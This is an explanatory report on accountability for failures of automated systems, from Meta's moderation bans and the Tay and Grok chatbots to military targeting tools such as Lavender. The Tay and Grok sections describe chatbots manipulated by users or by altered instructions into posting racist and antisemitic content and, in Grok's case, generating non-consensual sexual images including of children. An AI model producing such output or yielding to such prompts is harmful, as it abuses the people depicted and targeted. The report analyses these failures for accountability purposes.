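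More than 500 people contacted the BBC, many of them to say that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and the BBC understood that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the ban in June. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong". Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

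Ryan's case doesn't fit the label "technical error", because a person had reviewed the decision and apparently made the same mistake. A young woman in Texas never learned which post had caused her ban. She had already appealed, but Instagram restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised it with Meta's press office. Very few people can get a journalist to take up their case.

These complaints don't establish that wrongful bans had become more common. The BBC did not verify users' claims that AI was to blame, and Meta said it had seen no significant increase in errors. However, BBC News reported that the chair of a South Korean parliamentary committee said Meta had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions in the country. The January changes offered these users little protection because Meta had kept its automated scanning for severe violations, including child exploitation.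 Schneider (2025) noted in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta widened its powers further in July, allowing itself to disable accounts that liked or saved child-abuse content.

Meta was also failing to remove serious threats. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a June 2026 decision, the Oversight Board considered an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta did not review the threats promptly. It acted after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and banned the user only after a second review. The Board agreed with the ban but was "seriously concerned" about the delay. The Board does not say whether the posts came before or after Meta's January 2025 changes, so the case can't show that those changes caused the delay.

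### Reasons, appeals and error rates

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post without finding anyone at fault. In the 2023 hostage case, Meta's software had removed a video of Hamas kidnapping a woman, which a user had posted to show the brutality of the attack. The Board agreed that the removal followed Meta's rules at the time but still overturned it. Meta had by then made an exception for such videos, but it applied only to selected accounts until November 16, when Meta extended it to everyone.

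The Oversight Board's policy recommendations do not bind Meta, and it cannot hear appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled. The Board received more than 750 public comments in the 2026 case, many from people who said they had received no explanation or could not appeal. It called on platforms to give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, let users appeal in writing and publish meaningful data on bans. In an early case, it had asked Facebook for its error rates. The company acknowledged that it calculated them separately for moderators and for automation, but refused to share them.

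The European Union has made similar duties law. Its Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and requires three things of them:

- **Reasons.** A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision.
- **Appeals.** Users can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not leave the answer to software alone. They can also go to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to court.
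- **Error rates.** Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest must break these down by official EU language.

A user does not have to prove a bug, bias or negligence to receive any of this. Fault matters only if the platform breaks these duties, because the European Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for doing so intentionally or negligently.

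The law has already given users in Europe a right to appeal when Meta demotes their posts. In 2023 Meta told Human Rights Watch that such appeals were "not available outside of the EU." The duty to publish error rates would do less for Palestinians, even those living in Europe, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language. Even in the EU, appeals may be inadequate. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals broke the law because users could not explain their side or submit evidence.

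## Grok and Tay: faulty updates, users' misuse and regulators' investigations

A chatbot writes its own posts, whereas Meta's software mostly judged what other people had written. So when a chatbot publishes something hateful or illegal, its developer can blame the users who prompted it, the employee who last changed it, or the code. Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have between them given all three explanations.

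### Tay: an attack and an oversight

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter. Motherboard reported that the company had built it to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding." Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had drawn it into offensive conversations, and it was posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut Tay down and at first said only that it was "making some adjustments."

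On March 25 Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but admitted that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight", PCWorld reported. "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time," he wrote.

Lee said that users had helped cause the failure, but he did not use this to excuse the company. He did not explain how the attack worked, however, so outsiders could not judge how bad the oversight was. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had then learned the phrases. If so, a simple test would have exposed the weakness. Lee also pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never faced this kind of abuse. Motherboard considered this a poor excuse, given Twitter's reputation.

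Microsoft meant to bring Tay back once it had fixed the problem. Staff briefly switched it on by accident during testing a week later, but the company never relaunched it. Companies usually resume an experiment after an update, but Tay had no paying customers and Microsoft lost little by abandoning it.

### An unauthorised change, May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on X, as Musk renamed Twitter after buying it. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. One of them was a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

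The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The episode lasted a few hours, and Grok stayed in service. xAI reversed the change, published its prompts, and promised a 24-hour monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported.

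The explanation fits what happened, since a new instruction would account for replies unrelated to the question. But Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI also said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Whoever changed the prompt broke a rule, but the review's designers had left it possible for an employee to change Grok's instructions for millions of people without anyone's approval.

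xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) noted. By May it therefore knew about the weakness, and failing to close it looks more like negligence than bad luck. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Their identity mattered because Musk himself had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". Without a name or a record of the change, nobody outside could check that it was really unauthorised.

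### A code update, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening, though people could still use it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

Musk first blamed the users, or at least Grok's readiness to obey them, writing on July 9 that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12 xAI apologised and instead blamed an update to code that ran before the chatbot, which had accidentally restored some discarded instructions, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The instructions, meant to make Grok reply more like a human, led it to echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. The update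 had been live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system around it.

The company added that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The same day, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative).

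Both can be partly right. The update explains why the posts appeared on July 8 and not a week earlier, but an instruction to sound human does not produce praise of Hitler unless the model is already capable of it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that developers initially train such models on unfiltered internet text, and that the changes to Grok appeared to have made it more likely to reproduce the toxic parts of that text.

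This time xAI did not call the change unauthorised, so the company was responsible for releasing it. In May it had promised checks on edits to the prompt, but in July the harmful instructions came through the code, which those checks may not have covered. Testing the updated chatbot on a few hundred hostile posts might have caught the fault whether it came from the prompt or the code. xAI nevertheless launched its next model, Grok 4, within days.

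### Users' misuse, January 2026

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok. People soon found that if they posted a photograph of a woman or child and asked Grok to undress her, Grok would publish the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including 23,000 of children. Almost 30 percent of the images of children that the group found were still on X at least a week after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

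X put the responsibility on users, warning in early January that people who got Grok to make illegal content would be treated like those who upload it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of the statement. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users.

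X then limited the feature to paying subscribers, and by January 15, about three weeks after the launch, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from making intimate images of people. xAI had acted faster in the earlier cases, reversing the unauthorised prompt within hours and pausing Grok's public replies within a day of the July update. Undoing a bad change is easier than restricting a new feature that is attracting users.

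Despite the restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

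X was right that people had asked for these images, and many of those people probably committed crimes. But the users who corrupted Tay had to exploit a weakness that Microsoft had missed, whereas Grok's users mostly typed a plain request into a feature that worked as offered. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had existed for years, so anyone launching a photo editor on a large social network could have predicted that some users would try this. Like Tesla's warnings to drivers, X's threat to punish users made them responsible for how they used the product. It did not address whether the company should have designed the product for people who would ignore the warning.

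### From misuse to breach of duty

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after receiving promises of better safeguards. Regulators elsewhere left it running and asked what the companies had done to prevent the misuse.

| Authority | What it is trying to establish | Possible penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, kept illegal images from people in Britain and removed them quickly | Up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open since January 12; no findings published |
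| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Open since January; no outcome |
| Attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia | Whether the companies weakened safeguards for profit and misled the public about them | Civil penalties, court orders and the return of profits | Lawsuits filed on November 23 |

Ofcom's main questions concern X's own conduct, so blaming users does not answer them. One is whether X updated its risk assessment before launching the image editor, since Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to do so before making a significant change. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's restrictions in January but continued investigating "what went wrong". In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It dropped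 its inquiry into whether children could see pornography on X, without making a finding, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks.

The Act has a large gap, however. Ofcom could examine images that Grok posted on X, but it had no power to investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explained. The regulator's reach therefore depended on where a user made the picture, which is irrelevant to the woman in it. Britain's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

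Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must identify the risks of its own service. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If it agrees with her, the breach began when X left Grok out of its reports, before anyone had misused the image editor. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

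The Commission did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X has challenged that fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge. The dispute may make the Commission more cautious about Grok.

Oregon and Virginia make a more serious accusation. They are suing X, xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and SpaceX, the Musk company that owns both. Virginia alleges in its complaint that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users and advertised a "spicy" setting designed for making nude images. It calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The states also say the companies lied when they assured the public that they had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

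These are allegations, and SpaceX has responded with a statement about protecting children. Marketing nudity is some evidence that the companies accepted the risk of abuse, but it does not prove that anyone wanted illegal images. The claim about false assurances may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the companies' promises with Grok's output. California's case against Tesla's advertising succeeded on a similar basis. Several people are suing separately, including three teenagers in Tennessee. French prosecutors reportedly suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, which would be deliberate misconduct.

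### The EU ban on nudification apps

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the EU's AI Act did not include a ban on nudification. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament both added one in early 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then Grok's images had been in the news for weeks, and a coalition led by the children's rights group 5Rights had demanded a ban in February. The law's preamble does not name Grok, but refers to the "deployment and widespread use" of nudification systems. The timing suggests that Grok prompted lawmakers to add the ban, though nudification apps were already a problem.

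Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

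*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes two ways a provider can break the ban on AI systems that make material such as fake nude images of real people. One is by selling a system intended to make such material. The other is by selling a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Suppose a company sells a photo editor for holiday pictures, and a plain request to undress someone works nine times out of ten. The company would probably be breaking the ban even though it never intended that use, and so would a user who made the request. If the company had good filters and a skilled user rebuilt the software to remove them, probably only the user would be liable.

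This largely prevents companies from using predictable misuse by users as an excuse, but leaves some protection for companies that took precautions. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for such protection during the negotiations, particularly for open-source developers, who cannot control their software after release.

The ban would not have covered everything Grok did in January, because it excludes realistic pictures of partly dressed adults whose intimate parts are not visible. The research group AI Forensics examined posts mentioning Grok from the week of December 25 and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Many of those images might have been legal under the ban, even if the people in them had not consented to them.

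Critics also disagree about whether Europe needed a new prohibition. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, calls it rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and says lawmakers should have used the AI Act's regular review. Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have enforced its existing rules instead. Those rules, however, set no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026).

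On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that a day later nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Whether the ban applies to Grok will depend on how well Grok's current safeguards work. The Commission is taking comments until January 8, 2027, on draft guidelines explaining how the ban applies.

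## USS Vincennes, Patriot and Lavender: crew error, system error and accepted error rates

Armed forces used computers to identify targets long before companies released chatbots, and they have had to explain similar failures. After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy blamed human error by the crew. After Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators blamed the system more than the soldiers. Israeli officers who used a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza said the army had accepted in advance that about one target in ten would be wrong.

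### USS Vincennes: correct data and a mistaken crew

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and records its own data. Investigators could therefore compare the tapes with what the crew had told the captain, Will Rogers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences:

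| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A rapid descent toward the ship |
| Identification signal | Mode III, with the code the control tower had assigned | Mode II, a military signal, with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide | A turn off the route into an attack position |
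| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

The mistaken signal has a partly technical explanation. A sailor had set the identification equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. It may instead have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system.

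The altitude reports are harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out, yelling by the end, that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have displayed a climb. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is convinced of a threat rejects data that contradict it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

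In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause, because Aegis displayed the airliner with a fighter's icon. This is only partly right. The icon may well have discouraged doubts, but the crew had chosen the label themselves, and in the last minute they disregarded accurate altitude data from the same system when they would have done better to trust it more.

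### A system that "performed as designed"

Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit Aegis, according to Time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis had "performed as designed". He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and held Iran principally responsible for the shootdown because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight.

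In the same review, Crowe recommended redesigning the large screens that Rogers was watching. They could not display altitude in real time, so Rogers depended on what others told him. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he asked for further work on displays for rapid decisions. "Performed as designed" meant that the radar and computers had worked, but not necessarily that the design gave a captain under attack the information he needed.

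A better display might not have saved the airliner. The adviser had correct figures in front of him and did not look at them, and Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision, while his ship was turning hard and one of its guns was out of action. Crowe doubted the false altitude reports had changed the outcome, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

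US officials at first repeated the crew's version, that the airliner was outside the corridor and descending. They corrected this about a month later. They blamed stress for the crew's mistakes and denied negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigation faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying information he gave the captain. But the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would be disciplined, and that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. The released copy conceals the name of the person censured.

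The crew therefore only partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Blaming their mistakes protected the reputation of Aegis, but they were not punished as Rafaela Vasquez was after the Uber crash. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranian victims, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. It did not admit legal liability.

Crootof explains that families depend on such voluntary payments because the law leaves people harmed by wartime accidents without a remedy. War crimes require someone to have acted wilfully, and a state is responsible under international law only for a wrongful act. She considers both standards appropriate but wants a separate system for compensating the people harmed.

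### Patriot: soldiers trained to trust the software

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry identified several causes:

- **Misclassification.** The software took the descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world.
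- **Identification.** The battery received no friendly signal from the Tornado, probably because the jet's transponder had failed.
- **Autonomy.** The crew was working without its usual links to headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
- **Training.** The Army had taught the crew to recognise generic threats. It had spent less time on the weapons Iraq was likely to use and on spotting false alarms.

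The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer at a battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant this as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed the system to fire.

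In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained soldiers to trust it. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly, but in about a month of war Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

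With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software can cause a disaster. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that knew this might have hesitated, though hesitating over a real missile could also have led to deaths.

The task force recommended giving operators more control over firing, improving the identification of friendly aircraft and sharing more information between air-defence units. Neither its report nor the British findings recommended punishing the soldiers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's response, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people need much deeper training to supervise such a system than to follow its prompts.

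These findings were fairer to the crews than "operator error" would have been. They also divided responsibility among the people who wrote the software's criteria, planned the training, shipped the equipment and maintained the Tornado. The manufacturer faced little financial risk because, as Crootof notes, military contractors are indemnified against product liability. Investigators could still ask what had gone wrong, since nobody had planned to shoot down friendly aircraft.

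### Lavender: a score for almost everyone

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior militants in their homes, after a long investigation of each one. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, the army extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, which had tens of thousands of members, too many to investigate individually.

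According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Lavender gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and officers could move the threshold.

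About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that it had correctly linked 90 percent of them to Hamas. The army then approved its general use. The officers said that for junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was male. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each person and said he had "zero added value as a human". Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, so that the air force could bomb it.

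### What 10 percent means

At its peak, B. said, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If 10 percent were errors, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The officers did not say how many of them the army attacked.

The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent because of chance, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate would also change with the threshold, as it did with Meta's comment filters. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". If the error rate was 10 percent among 20,000 people with high scores, and lowering the threshold added 17,000 people with an error rate of 30 percent, the total would be 7,100 errors, or 19 percent of the 37,000.

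The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Police and civil defence workers sometimes received high scores because their communications resembled those of militants. A checker with a broad idea of "Hamas operative" would have counted some of these people as correct.

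The 10 percent error rate did not count family members and neighbours, for whom the army had a separate allowance. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant. If Lavender wrongly marked a man and a bomb killed him along with ten relatives, all 11 deaths could fall within what the army had approved.

B. defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical process more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He counted himself among the bereaved. People do make mistakes under strain, as the *Vincennes* crew did. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts to compare with Lavender's, and the army could have had an analyst examine the evidence for each person Lavender marked. Another officer said there was no time to do this for junior militants.

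### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also pointed out that members of organised armed groups are lawful targets under international law, a rule that applies regardless of rank.

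A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the safeguards. An analyst may not rely on Lavender alone to identify a target. A second intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in each case, so a fixed number of permitted deaths would break the rules. The IDF argues that its tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to existing intelligence. It also told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

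Most of the IDF's statements describe what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if soldiers broke the rules or did the required review in seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The two sides do contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions. A lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023, before the war, partly supports the officers. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people made the final decisions, and he did not call the system Lavender, so the lecture shows that the army had such a tool but not how officers later used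 it.

The officers' testimony also has weak points, since the officers are anonymous and their accounts differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, about as long as the army reportedly took to approve Lavender's general use. Another said the targets grew a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems, although the evidence suggests that the army used them more for speed than for accuracy.

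Later work has mostly supported the critics, without settling how Lavender was used. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post summarised a report that senior IDF officers had debated the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Such a conclusion depends heavily on how much checking analysts did, which the IDF disputes.

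### When the plan includes the error

If the officers are right, the army had no reason to treat a wrong target as a failure. The US Navy had to explain Flight 655 because it had not intended to shoot down an airliner, whereas an army that accepts a 10 percent error rate already has an explanation for each wrong target. "Mistakes were treated statistically", one officer said. He and his colleagues added that the army knew its brief checks would not catch the errors, so it would not have noticed if the rate had risen to 20 percent.

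The usual labels fit these deaths poorly. "Accident" is wrong because the army expected such errors. "Operator error" is wrong if the officer followed instructions, and so is "malfunction" if the system was as accurate as the sample had suggested. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's use of AI, but told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules".

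Responsibility therefore moves to whoever approved the error rate. That person's knowledge of the risk would also be easier to prove than Uber's or Tesla's, because the sample provided a numerical estimate of it before the bombing. The remaining question on the ladder of fault is whether going ahead was justified.

Accepting an error rate is not wrong in itself, and every army that fights will sometimes hit the wrong people. But patients who rely on an imperfect cancer detector risk an error for the sake of their own health, while a man whom Lavender wrongly marked gained nothing from its use. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target. Checking a sample of a target list measures its error rate but does not verify the remaining names. Suppose an officer knows that one of the ten men on a list is a civilian, but not which one. The list is 90 percent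 accurate, and the officer still has to try to identify the civilian before bombing anyone.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the related argument that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His article appeared in +972 Magazine, which also published the original investigation, so it is not independent confirmation. But it identifies a difficulty for investigators, who could examine every strike, find that each officer had followed the procedure, and never ask who had approved it.

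The IDF's denial protects the policy, but its version of events leaves more people to hold accountable for a particular death. If an analyst independently verified every target, a second officer approved it and a commander weighed the harm, then a strike on the wrong man means that at least one of them may have made a mistake. The military says it investigates "exceptional incidents".

Even on the officers' account, it may be hard to find one person who set the rate. Intelligence staff ran the sample, someone above them approved the general use of Lavender, and officers under pressure for more targets lowered the threshold. One source told Abraham that on a day when attacks had slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", and that in retrospect "it seems like a serious decision I made".

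## The school strike in Minab, 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 156 people, most of them children. Within two weeks, members of Congress were asking whether an AI system had picked the target. The American officials who have talked about the strike describe it as a mistake. Nobody has suggested that the US military accepted such an error in advance, the way Israeli officers said their army did with Lavender. The US military had also made similar mistakes before in which AI had no known part.

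### Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. Its targeting system first pointed to an open field, so the crew searched by eye for a building that fit the description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. Headquarters received the coordinates before the attack and did not notice that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list.

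The United States called this a "tragic incident", as Crootof recalls in her article about Minab. Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, announced in April 2016 that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands, retraining and removal from command, but nobody faced a criminal charge. The head of Central Command said people normally reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. The military paid families about $6,000 for each person killed.

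In August 2021, a drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bombing. He was an aid worker carrying containers of water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks, then called it a "tragic mistake". The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law and blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. In December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

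The official wording was nearly the same in both cases, but 16 people faced discipline for Kunduz and none for Kabul. The Kunduz inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement, while the Kabul crew, who killed ten civilians, apparently broke no rules. The military disciplined people for breaking rules, which fits Vaughan's distinction between misconduct and mistake.

### Project Maven's early trials

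The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to recognise vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google was its first big commercial partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over AI targeting, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It also classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike packages, according to Air Force Times.

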